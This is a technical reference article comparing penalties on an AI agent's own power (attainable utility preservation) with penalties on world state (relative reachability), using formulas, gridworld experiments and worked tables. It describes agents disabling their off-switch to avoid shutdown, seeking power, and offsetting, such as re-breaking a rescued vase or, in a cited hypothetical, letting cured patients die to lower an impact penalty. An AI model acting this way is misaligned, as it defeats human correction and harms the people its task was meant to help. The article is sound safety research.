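# Penalizing an AI agent's own power compared with penalizing changes to the world: worked test cases

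## Side effects and the two quantities a penalty can track

In AI safety research, an agent is any program or robot that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and a side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require. Side effects are a problem because people rarely write down everything they want left alone, and a goal that mentions only one part of the world gives the agent no reason to avoid changing the rest.

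*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and it would break a vase if it took the shortest path. It could go around the vase and reach B slightly later. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but only the first could avoid it and still complete its task. A good method should spare the vase and allow the eggs to be broken, without anyone having listed vases or eggs beforehand.

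Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a designer who penalizes the agent for breaking the vase would also have to think of the electrical socket it might short out, the walls it might damage, and every other possible disruption. They also suggested that unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average because people may already have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

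Some side effects also can't be undone by correcting the agent's goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, describe goal-setting as a game with many rounds, in which designers give the agent a goal, watch what it does, fix the goal and try again. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose one round. If it wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the goal won't repair the machine.

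### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most of the technical work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. A room of nine squares with one vase has at most eighteen states, because the agent can be in any of nine places and the vase can be whole or broken. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as moving left, which leads to a next state either with certainty or with some probability. A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

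The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 usually written as γ, determines how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The *value* of a state is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from there with the best possible policy. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a door two steps away, the value is 0.81. If the agent then pushes a crate into the way, so that the door is four steps away, the value falls to about 0.66. The same calculation works for a reward function that nobody has asked the agent to pursue, so a researcher can measure what an agent could achieve as well as what it does.

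The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. It is used as a point of comparison because measuring what an agent caused requires knowing what would have happened without it. This is easy to compute in a small simulated world but may not be elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues mention the awkward case of a robot that stops what it is doing while carrying a heavy box.

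### Task reward minus a weighted penalty

Most proposals share one form:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The penalty measures how much the agent has changed things, by whatever measure the designer prefers, and β is its weight. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) write the same thing as U = u − μR in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, and Turner and colleagues use λ for the weight. Krakovna and colleagues reject the alternative, a flat prohibition, as a general solution because an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable can never make an omelette, however large the reward.

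Suppose, with invented numbers, that the straight path to B is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 1. With a penalty weight of β, the straight path yields 10 − β, so the agent takes the detour whenever β is above 1. If the omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs carries a penalty of 3, cooking yields 50 − 3β, which beats doing nothing as long as β stays below about 16.7. Any weight between 1 and about 16.7 therefore makes the agent both avoid the vase and cook the omelette. At a lower weight, such as 0.5, it breaks the vase, and at a higher one, such as 20, it doesn't cook.

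In this arithmetic the penalty for the eggs is higher than the penalty for the vase. The agent still makes the omelette because the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, and a large enough reward would also lead it to break the vase. If the straight path were worth 30, for example, the agent would walk through the vase at β = 10. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against this by capping the task reward at a level of performance that is not too hard to approach, while leaving the penalty unbounded.

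Choosing the weight is still imprecise. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent starts to act. She acknowledged that lowering it in big steps might skip the useful range. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the weight had an exact upper limit of 1, above which the agent never finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing more, so finishing carried a scaled penalty of 1 against a task reward of 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight during operation by conformal methods, statistical procedures that here give a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

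### The agent's power and the state of the world

The penalty could measure how much the agent's own power has changed, meaning its ability to achieve goals, including goals it does not have. Suppose an office agent whose task is to file one report copies down an administrator's password along the way. No file has changed, and the agent's memory holds only a few more characters, so a penalty based on how far the world has moved from its earlier state would be close to zero. But the agent could now read, alter or delete almost anything on the network, so an own-power penalty would be large.

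A penalty can also track the state of the world, measured by which states hold or which states the agent can still bring about. For example, an agent that has to carry a box down a corridor might unnecessarily paint the white wall blue. If it has no white paint, it can no longer bring about any state with a white wall, and a world-state measure that distinguishes wall colours would count that as a loss. But the agent can still carry boxes, open doors and earn money as well as before, so an own-power penalty would be close to zero unless one of the goals used to measure its power concerns the wall's colour.

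The examples separate the two quantities cleanly because they omit details. Relative reachability, the best-known world-state measure, also depends on what the agent can do, since it measures which states the agent can reach. In its usual form it counts only losses, so the password does not affect it, but the password would affect a version that also counted gains. Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of their method. The two quantities are distinct, but the published penalties based on them are more similar than their names suggest.

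### How the two ideas developed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses both ideas. Amodei and colleagues considered an "impact regularizer" that penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial one. They noted that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people, and suggested comparing with a world in which the agent stays passive. Separately, they considered penalizing the agent's influence. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there.

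"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers empowerment as a measure of an agent's influence. Empowerment is an information-theoretic quantity for how much an agent's actions can determine future states. An agent locked in a small room has little of it, and an agent with a key has more. But empowerment captures precision of control better than size of effect. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent has maximum empowerment if a bystander writes down its every move, even if this has little effect on the world.

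Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalizing changes to the world, measured by comparing the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which it never starts. To make the comparison manageable, they suggested describing each world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI if switching it on shifted the probabilities of those facts. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them.

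Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. It replaced the distance between states with the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, which lets a penalty distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. A few months later, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) described impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Turner rejected definitions based on particle positions, object identities or lists of variables, and said that reachable states were not quite right either. Under his definition, painting cars pink has low impact, while filling the universe with pink cars has high impact because little else remains possible afterwards. The resulting method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals it was not instructed to pursue.

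AUP measures changes in what the agent itself can attain. Turner wrote that one might expect it to concern what humanity can attain, but that this was complicated, and that the agent's own attainable utility gave better behaviour as a stand-in. This substitution matters for several of the test cases. It also separates AUP from the theory Turner set out a year later under his screen name. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argued that people find an event impactful when it changes their own ability to get what they want. Examples include losing one's keys and failing a critical test, which change very little of the world but matter a great deal to the person concerned. When a commenter objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate impact in this sense, Turner answered that the theory describes why people find things impactful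 and is not yet a proposal for what to build.

By 2020 Turner's emphasis had moved from side effects to power. In a later review of his 2018 post, he called power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed agency and asked what would happen if an agent were penalized for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. The title of his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reflects this change.

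### What a test case can prove

Amodei and colleagues had already proposed toy experiments with a block to move and many vases to avoid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) implemented the idea in software as small grid worlds, including one where an agent can push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. Krakovna and colleagues added worlds that test whether the penalty itself creates bad incentives, and Turner and colleagues ran their agents in five such worlds. In most of these experiments, the designers score the agent on a measure of what they really wanted, which the agent never observes.

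Daniel Filan, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), collected many of these situations in *Test Cases for Impact Measures*. CHAI announced the post in *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures* (February 2019). Its fourteen cases range from the vase in the middle of a room to a breakfast that decides an election. Each gives a situation, the behaviour Filan would want, and usually some remarks on which methods produce it. He wanted the discussion to focus on how systems should behave rather than on which principles look most beautiful. He also expected that he had given the wrong answer for at least one case, or that at least one case made no sense.

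A failed test is strong evidence against a penalty. If the code is correct and an agent with the penalty takes the bad action, then the penalty rewards that action in at least one possible world, whatever the general arguments for it. Running the code also catches reasoning errors. Filan told Krakovna on AXRP that when he reread his collection, he found he had been wrong about what relative reachability does in one of his examples.

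Passing these tests is limited evidence that a penalty works. Krakovna and colleagues call good behaviour in their worlds a bare minimum for an agent to be safe and useful. They chose the weight for each penalty by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping whichever scored best on the hidden measure. Their results therefore show that a good weight exists among those eight, but not that a designer without access to that measure would find it. Sometimes an agent passes only because of the world's layout. In one world, a crude penalty for making the starting state unreachable produces good behaviour only because that state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty never varies.

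Test cases can also be too easy to pass. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post pointed out that a constant penalty, set above what the agent's budget allows, would satisfy nearly every criterion on Turner's list, since it would stop the agent from doing anything. The test cases include the omelette to rule out such penalties. The commenter also argued that failing to think of a bad scenario does not show that a measure has captured the right concept. When Filan asked in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* why Turner did not start from test cases, Turner replied that discussions of them tend to mix different concerns, because people have different ideas of what a low-impact agent is for.

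Comparing penalties on power with penalties on world state is also difficult in practice, because penalties usually differ in several respects at once. When Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, the reachability agent compared its situation with a world in which it had never acted, counted only losses, and used a weight of 0.2. The standard AUP planning agent compared acting with not acting at each step, counted both gains and losses, and used a weight of 0.67. Any of these choices could explain a difference in the two agents' behaviour. Turner and colleagues therefore also ran versions of AUP with a single choice altered, and Krakovna and colleagues tested nearly every combination of comparison and measure, so one can change only the quantity the penalty tracks and keep the rest fixed.

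## How relative reachability and attainable utility are calculated

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility (AU) both compare the agent's situation with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as d(s; b), where s is the state the agent has just reached, b is the baseline state, and d is the *deviation measure*, a rule that turns the difference between two states into a single number. RR and AU are two choices of d, and the designer can combine either with any baseline.

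### Relative reachability

Reachability measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. For two states x and y,

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ can differ from the one in the agent's task. If the agent is already in y, then N is 0 and the reachability is 1. If y is three steps away and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is 0. The reachability of y from x equals the value of x under a reward function that gives 1 for reaching y and 0 otherwise.

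With γ set to 1, distance does not affect reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this *undiscounted* reachability equals the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching y, so in a world without chance it is always 1 or 0. The two versions treat reversible changes differently. If an agent pushes a crate in front of a door and has to walk around it from then on, discounted reachability falls for every state beyond the door, but undiscounted reachability stays at 1 because the agent can still get there.

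The simplest penalty based on reachability is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where taking the shortest route to the goal gets the box stuck in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back from there, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, so the penalty is 1 for both and the agent takes the shorter one. This penalty got the lowest possible score with every baseline.

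Relative reachability looks at all states instead of only the baseline state:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. For each state x, the loss is how reachable x is from the baseline minus how reachable it is now, or 0 if the result is negative. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. With this measure, the agent took the longer route.

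Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and an agent that can break either one. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The discounted penalty is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 with γ = 0.9. It is lower because one of the lost states was a step away, so its reachability was 0.9 rather than 1.

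The same arithmetic limits how well RR distinguishes small damage from large. A hundred vases have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of intact and broken, and breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all hundred leaves a single combination, for a penalty just under 1, which is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. This result depends on treating each combination as an indivisible state, a choice that researchers dispute.

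The exact calculation also requires the reachability between every pair of states. A room with 18 states has 324 pairs, and a realistic environment has far too many to compute. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and giving more weight to states that people care about. For large worlds, where an agent can rarely restore a state exactly, they define a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state.

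### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. Its formula uses *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) for a reward function is the most discounted reward the agent can collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that reward function. The AUP penalty, as defined by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, is

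penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

with one term for each auxiliary reward function. Each term is the difference between what the agent could achieve for that goal after acting and what it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so gains and losses both raise the penalty. The full reward is

AUP reward(s, a) = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

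scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

In an invented example, an agent has three auxiliary goals, for which it could collect 10, 10 and 20 if it did nothing. After a certain action, it could collect 9, 12 and 20. The penalty is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the scale is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40, which gives a ratio of 0.075. With Turner and colleagues' default weight, λ = 0.67, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.05.

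The penalty is divided by a scale because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 would not change the best way to pursue those goals, but it would make the penalty 100 times larger. Dividing by the scale cancels this. It does not cancel the effect of adding a constant to every reward, which makes the scale larger without changing the penalty before division. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which cancels both effects. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a later version of the formula that divides by the number of auxiliary reward functions.

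The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything a person wants. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five were enough. They had expected to need an enormous number if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, but in practice these abilities are related. For example, an agent that has been destroyed can't achieve any goal, and one that moves faster can achieve most goals sooner.

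One drawback of random goals is that the penalty is rarely exactly zero, because almost any move changes the agent's distance from some rewarding state. The thesis proves that this effect stays small. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the average difference in attainable utility between two states is below 1 if the agent can go from either to the other in a single step. The upper limit for any two states is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments.

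### Baselines and inaction rollouts

There are three common baselines. In one example, a robot is in a kitchen where an ice cube is melting on the counter. The robot moves a chair early on and opens a drawer much later, after the ice has melted.

- The *starting state* baseline is the kitchen as it was when the robot began: ice frozen, chair in its old place, drawer shut.
- The *inaction* baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had never done anything: ice melted, chair in its old place, drawer shut.
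- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had skipped only its last action: ice melted, chair moved, drawer shut.

The starting state baseline therefore penalizes the robot for the ice, which can lead it to interfere with changes it did not cause. The inaction baseline does not penalize the robot for the ice but penalizes it for the chair at every step, which can lead it to undo even the good results of its work. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the chair once, when the robot moves it. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), calls the last two baselines "initial inaction" and "future inaction".

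Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world suits people's goals. The starting state goes with the assumption that people have already arranged things well, and inaction with the assumption that processes already under way will arrange them well. Stepwise inaction goes with the assumption that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

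A baseline is a reference point for measuring impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from a reference value for judging how well an agent performs, and a case from Krakovna and colleagues illustrates why the two can differ. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the stepwise baseline gives no penalty for it. Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

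The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end and break two steps later. Right after the action the vase is still whole, so there is little to penalize. By the time it breaks, the baseline branches off from a state in which the vase was already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too, and the comparison never pairs a broken vase with a whole one.

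An *inaction rollout* fixes this by forecasting what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty then compares the forecast from the state after the action with the forecast from the state after a no-op. On AXRP, Daniel Filan described this as comparing acting and then doing nothing for ten minutes with doing nothing for ten minutes and one step, and Turner largely agreed.

Turner and colleagues give a numerical example of how much this can matter. An auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the one-step penalty is 1. If the agent instead does nothing until the deadline has passed,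 it is switched off and can get no more reward, so comparing the two forecasts at that point gives a penalty of about 250.

There are two ways of scoring a rollout. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, agents that planned with a model of the world compared attainable utilities at a single point, the ninth time step. This is simple, but it misses anything that happens later. They report that the length made no difference to their results as long as it left time for the relevant events. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole forecast, with less weight on later steps:

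rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is the reachability or attainable utility after k steps of inaction. For the vase on the belt, suppose the agent could still rescue it until it breaks. The reachability of a state with a whole vase is then 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.99 the rollout value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99), or about 0.02. If the vase had stayed off the belt it would be 1, so the loss of 0.98 appears at the moment the agent puts the vase down.

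### One formula for both measures

Krakovna and colleagues show that RR and AU are both cases of what they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is something the agent might achieve, Vₓ is how well the agent can achieve x from a given state, wₓ is a weight, and f is a *summary function* that determines how a difference in Vₓ counts toward the penalty.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
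|---|---|---|
| What x stands for | each state of the world | each auxiliary reward function |
| Vₓ | how easily the agent can reach the state | the most reward the agent can collect |
| Weight | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions, or 1 / scale |
| Usual summary function | truncated difference: only losses count | absolute difference: gains and losses count |

The summary function can be chosen independently of everything else in the table. The *truncated difference* is max(difference, 0), and the *absolute difference* is the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. In one two-vase example, the agent has broken the first vase, while in the baseline the second vase is broken instead. Relative to the baseline, one state has become unreachable and another has become reachable. Truncated RR counts only the loss and gives 0.25, while absolute RR counts both and gives 0.5.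 Turner and colleagues count gains mainly because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to achieve things. Krakovna and colleagues caution that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements people would want.

To turn AU into RR, the designer uses one auxiliary reward function per state, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and switches to the truncated difference. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't return to the state later in the same episode, because otherwise it could collect the reward repeatedly. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that can stay in a state forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, although the reachability of its current state is only 1. If the agent could stay in every state, all the values would be ten times too large and the weights could correct for it. But if the agent can stay in some states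 and only pass through others, the values are no longer proportional to reachability. When Turner and colleagues built an RR agent from their own code, they dealt with this by capping every Q-value at 1.

The RR penalty therefore depends on what the agent can do. Undiscounted RR is 0.5 for the agent that painted a white wall blue and had no white paint, if the wall's two colours divide the states evenly. It is 0 for a second agent that did the same but has plenty of white paint. The penalty can also depend on what the agent knows. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability from the moves the agent had made so far, so a state counted as unreachable until the agent had found a way to it.

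Naiff and Goel call both measures "indexical" because they depend on what the agent itself can attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly says that the futures protected by AUP and the future-task approach, a later relative of RR, are the agent's own options. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare long lists of facts. Naiff and Goel write this comparison as a distance between two lists of features, one for the actual world and one for the baseline. The distance includes no term for the agent's abilities, so it would give the two painters the same penalty.

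Relative reachability and attainable utility differ in degree. Relative reachability measures how well the agent can reach each exact state, while attainable utility measures how much reward it can collect under a chosen set of reward functions. They also differ in whether they count gains in ability as well as losses, though a designer can choose either option for both measures.

### How much it costs to lose half the options

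The choice of goals can still greatly change the size of a penalty. The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose an agent can go to any of n states and stay there forever, and is so patient that travel time doesn't matter. Each goal is an auxiliary reward function that gives every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each goal, the agent does best by staying in the state with the highest reward, so its attainable utility per step is the highest of n random numbers.

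The chance that all n numbers are below z is zⁿ. The average of the highest is therefore the integral of 1 − zⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). For one and two states this gives 1/2 and 2/3, the values Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

If the agent's action permanently puts half of the states out of reach, average attainable utility falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + 2).

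| States at first (n) | Average AU before | Average AU after | Loss in AU | Undiscounted RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.076 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

RR is 0.5 in every case, because half of the states have become unreachable. The loss in AU shrinks roughly as 1/n. Dividing by the scale barely changes this, since the attainable utility before the loss is already close to 1. The choice of summary function makes no difference, because nothing becomes easier to achieve and truncated and absolute differences are therefore equal.

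The loss is small because the best of many options is easy to replace. For half of the auxiliary goals, the best state is still available, so the agent loses nothing. For the other half, the agent has to settle for the best of the remaining states, but the highest of 500 random numbers is almost certainly very close to 1. Under RR, each state is a separate goal that no other state can satisfy, so losing a state takes that goal from fully achievable to impossible.

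A designer could try to make up for this with a larger weight, but no single weight makes the two measures agree on both small and large losses. If the agent with 1,000 states loses all but one of them, AU falls by 0.499, about 500 times as much as when the agent loses half. RR rises only from 0.5 to 0.999. An AU penalty with random goals therefore barely changes as the agent loses options while many remain, but rises sharply when few are left.

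These figures assume uniformly distributed rewards. If most states were worth little and a few were worth a great deal, the best state would be harder to replace. With exponentially distributed rewards, for example, cutting the number of reachable states from 1,000 to 500 would lower average attainable utility by about 9 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Auxiliary goals that only a few states can satisfy would bring AU even closer to RR.

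A small penalty can also be enough to prevent damage. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, AUP agents with random auxiliary goals kept the crate out of the corner. With their discount factor, each extra step to the goal reduces the agent's reward by only about 0.4 percent, so even a slight penalty can make the longer route the better one. A penalty that small would not stop an agent that had much to gain from the damage.

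### Adding up changes goal by goal or measuring total power

An own-power penalty could also use a single measure of the agent's overall power, such as POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues define. To calculate it, they average the agent's optimal value over a distribution of reward functions and subtract the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. They then rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

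"Optimal" here means the best that any policy could do, which can overstate a real agent's power. As the paper points out, there is a policy that has its reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. The paper also gives a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

Penalizing changes in total power differs from penalizing changes goal by goal. Suppose an agent trades its white paint for blue. Before the trade, it could collect 10 for a goal that needs white paint and 10 for a goal that needs blue. Afterward, it could collect 5 and 15. The average is 10 both times, so a penalty on the change in the average is zero. The AUP penalty adds the absolute changes and comes to 5 + 5 = 10. Turner pointed out on AXRP that AUP takes the absolute value for each auxiliary goal before averaging.

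The thesis proves that the goal-by-goal average is never smaller than the change in the overall average. So if every goal's attainable utility has barely changed, the agent's total power has barely changed either. But total power can stay nearly the same while attainable utility for some goals changes substantially, as in the paint example.

The agent that can settle in any of n states illustrates the size of the gap. Suppose it starts with ten reachable states, then loses five and gains five that were previously out of reach. It can still choose among ten, so its average attainable utility stays at 10/11 and its total power does not change. Measured goal by goal, attainable utility changes by about 0.057 on average. Truncated RR is 0.33, because five of the fifteen states in this world have become unreachable, and absolute RR is 0.67.

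Empowerment, another single total, is the largest possible *mutual information* between the agent's actions and what it observes a given number of steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about in that many steps. An agent that can bring about eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Halving the number of options lowers its empowerment by one bit, whether it had eight or a thousand.

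A penalty on lost empowerment also doesn't apply when an agent exchanges some options for an equal number of others, because it depends only on the number of options. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent may be able to reach as many states as before, in which case it receives no penalty for the loss of the sushi.

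Turner, Smith and colleagues describe further problems caused by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. In one small world, the agent's empowerment goes up and down depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, and never settles. In another example, the agent has equal empowerment in two worlds, although only one lets it choose where it is halfway through independently of where it ends up. POWER ranks that pair correctly, because some goals depend on the whole path. But a penalty on changes in POWER would still let the agent offset destroying one option by acquiring another.

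## Offsetting: undoing a good result to lower the penalty

Offsetting means undoing the result of one's own action to lower the penalty. Krakovna (2018) called it "overcompensation" in *AI Safety*, a blog post on relative reachability, and described the example that researchers still use. An agent is rewarded for saving a vase that is about to break, and penalized for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then breaks the vase to lower the penalty, since the vase would have broken anyway.

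The same incentive could do much more harm elsewhere. Arbital's *Low impact* lists offsetting as a foreseeable difficulty for an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If impact means the expected distance from the outcome in which the AI does nothing, every patient who survives increases it, so the AI could lower its penalty by making sure that the cured patients die of something else.

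When Turner and colleagues compared the two penalties, the RR agent offset its rescue of a vase and the AUP agent did not. The experiments suggest that this difference has a cause other than whether the penalty is on the agent's power or on the state of the world.

### The two sets of experiments

Krakovna and colleagues used a Q-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. They combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with eight measures:

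- unreachability of the baseline state, with and without discounting
- RR with and without discounting, each with truncated and absolute differences
- discounted AU with truncated and absolute differences

The experiments do not include undiscounted AU because the calculation did not settle on stable values. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, each a single attempt from the starting position. The agent began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and then followed what it had learned for the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired one.

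The researchers kept the best of eight penalty weights each time, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight gave good behaviour.

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents. One had no penalty, one had the RR penalty and one had the standard AUP penalty. The other four each had a version of AUP with something changed: one used the starting state baseline, one used the inaction baseline, one counted only losses, and one ("model-free") looked a single step ahead instead of forecasting with a model of the world. They tested all seven in five small worlds:

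| World | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner |
| Damage | bumping into a person |
| Correction | disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | rescuing a vase and putting it back in danger |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

An episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. An agent could therefore score 1 for completing the task without the side effect, 0 for doing nothing and −1 for completing the task but causing the side effect. For each trial, the researchers drew 30 new random auxiliary reward functions, and the agent spent 6,000 episodes learning how much reward it could collect under each.

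### The crate in the corner

Both teams used the world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues call it Box, and Turner and colleagues call it Options. Agents without a penalty took that route in both experiments. RR and AU came close to the best possible score in Box with all three baselines, and all six agents with a penalty passed Options.

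*Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post on the same AUP experiments, explains the result by the agent's loss of power, which is much greater when it wedges the crate in the corner than when it pushes the crate to the right. RR also gives the corner route the higher penalty. In this world, the agent's power is largely its ability to move itself and the crate around, so the two penalties measure nearly the same loss.

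Unreachability failed because it gives both routes the maximum penalty, and changing the weight cannot fix this. In Box, reaching the goal adds 50 to the score and each move subtracts 1. If the safe route takes two extra moves, it scores 2 less than the short one. Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 300 lowers both scores but never makes the safe route better. RR and AU give a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, so with a suitable weight, the difference in penalty can exceed the 2 points lost to the extra moves.

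AUP's results still depend on its settings. In Options, Turner and colleagues found that the side effect began to appear at small penalty weights. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even moving incurred a high penalty. The best discount factor was about 0.996. Performance fell as the factor approached 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

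### The vase on the conveyor belt

In the vase world, a vase will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An agent without a penalty does well, scoring 0.98 in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, because it has no reason to touch the vase again after collecting the reward. This world is a test of whether the penalty itself causes bad behaviour.

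With the inaction baseline, offsetting happens in four steps:

1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward.
2. In the baseline, where the agent never acted, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The real vase is still whole.
3. The agent pays a penalty at every step for this difference.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the two situations match again, and the penalty stops.

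Whether putting the vase back is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. Let p be the penalty per step, including its weight, and let k be the number of steps left after the rescue. Let m be the number of steps the agent needs to put the vase back and wait for it to break, and let c be the cost of the extra moves. Leaving the vase alone costs p × k, while putting it back costs p × m + c. Putting it back is therefore better when

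p × (k − m) > c

Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 50 for the rescue, set the episode length at 20 steps and subtracted nothing for moving, so c was 0. The figures below assume that the rescue takes 2 steps, which leaves k = 18, and that m = 4. They ignore discounting and treat the penalty as constant.

| Penalty per step (p) | Do nothing | Rescue and keep safe | Rescue and put back |
|---|---|---|---|
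| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 48.2 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 46 |
| 10 | 0 | −130 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | −220 | −10 |

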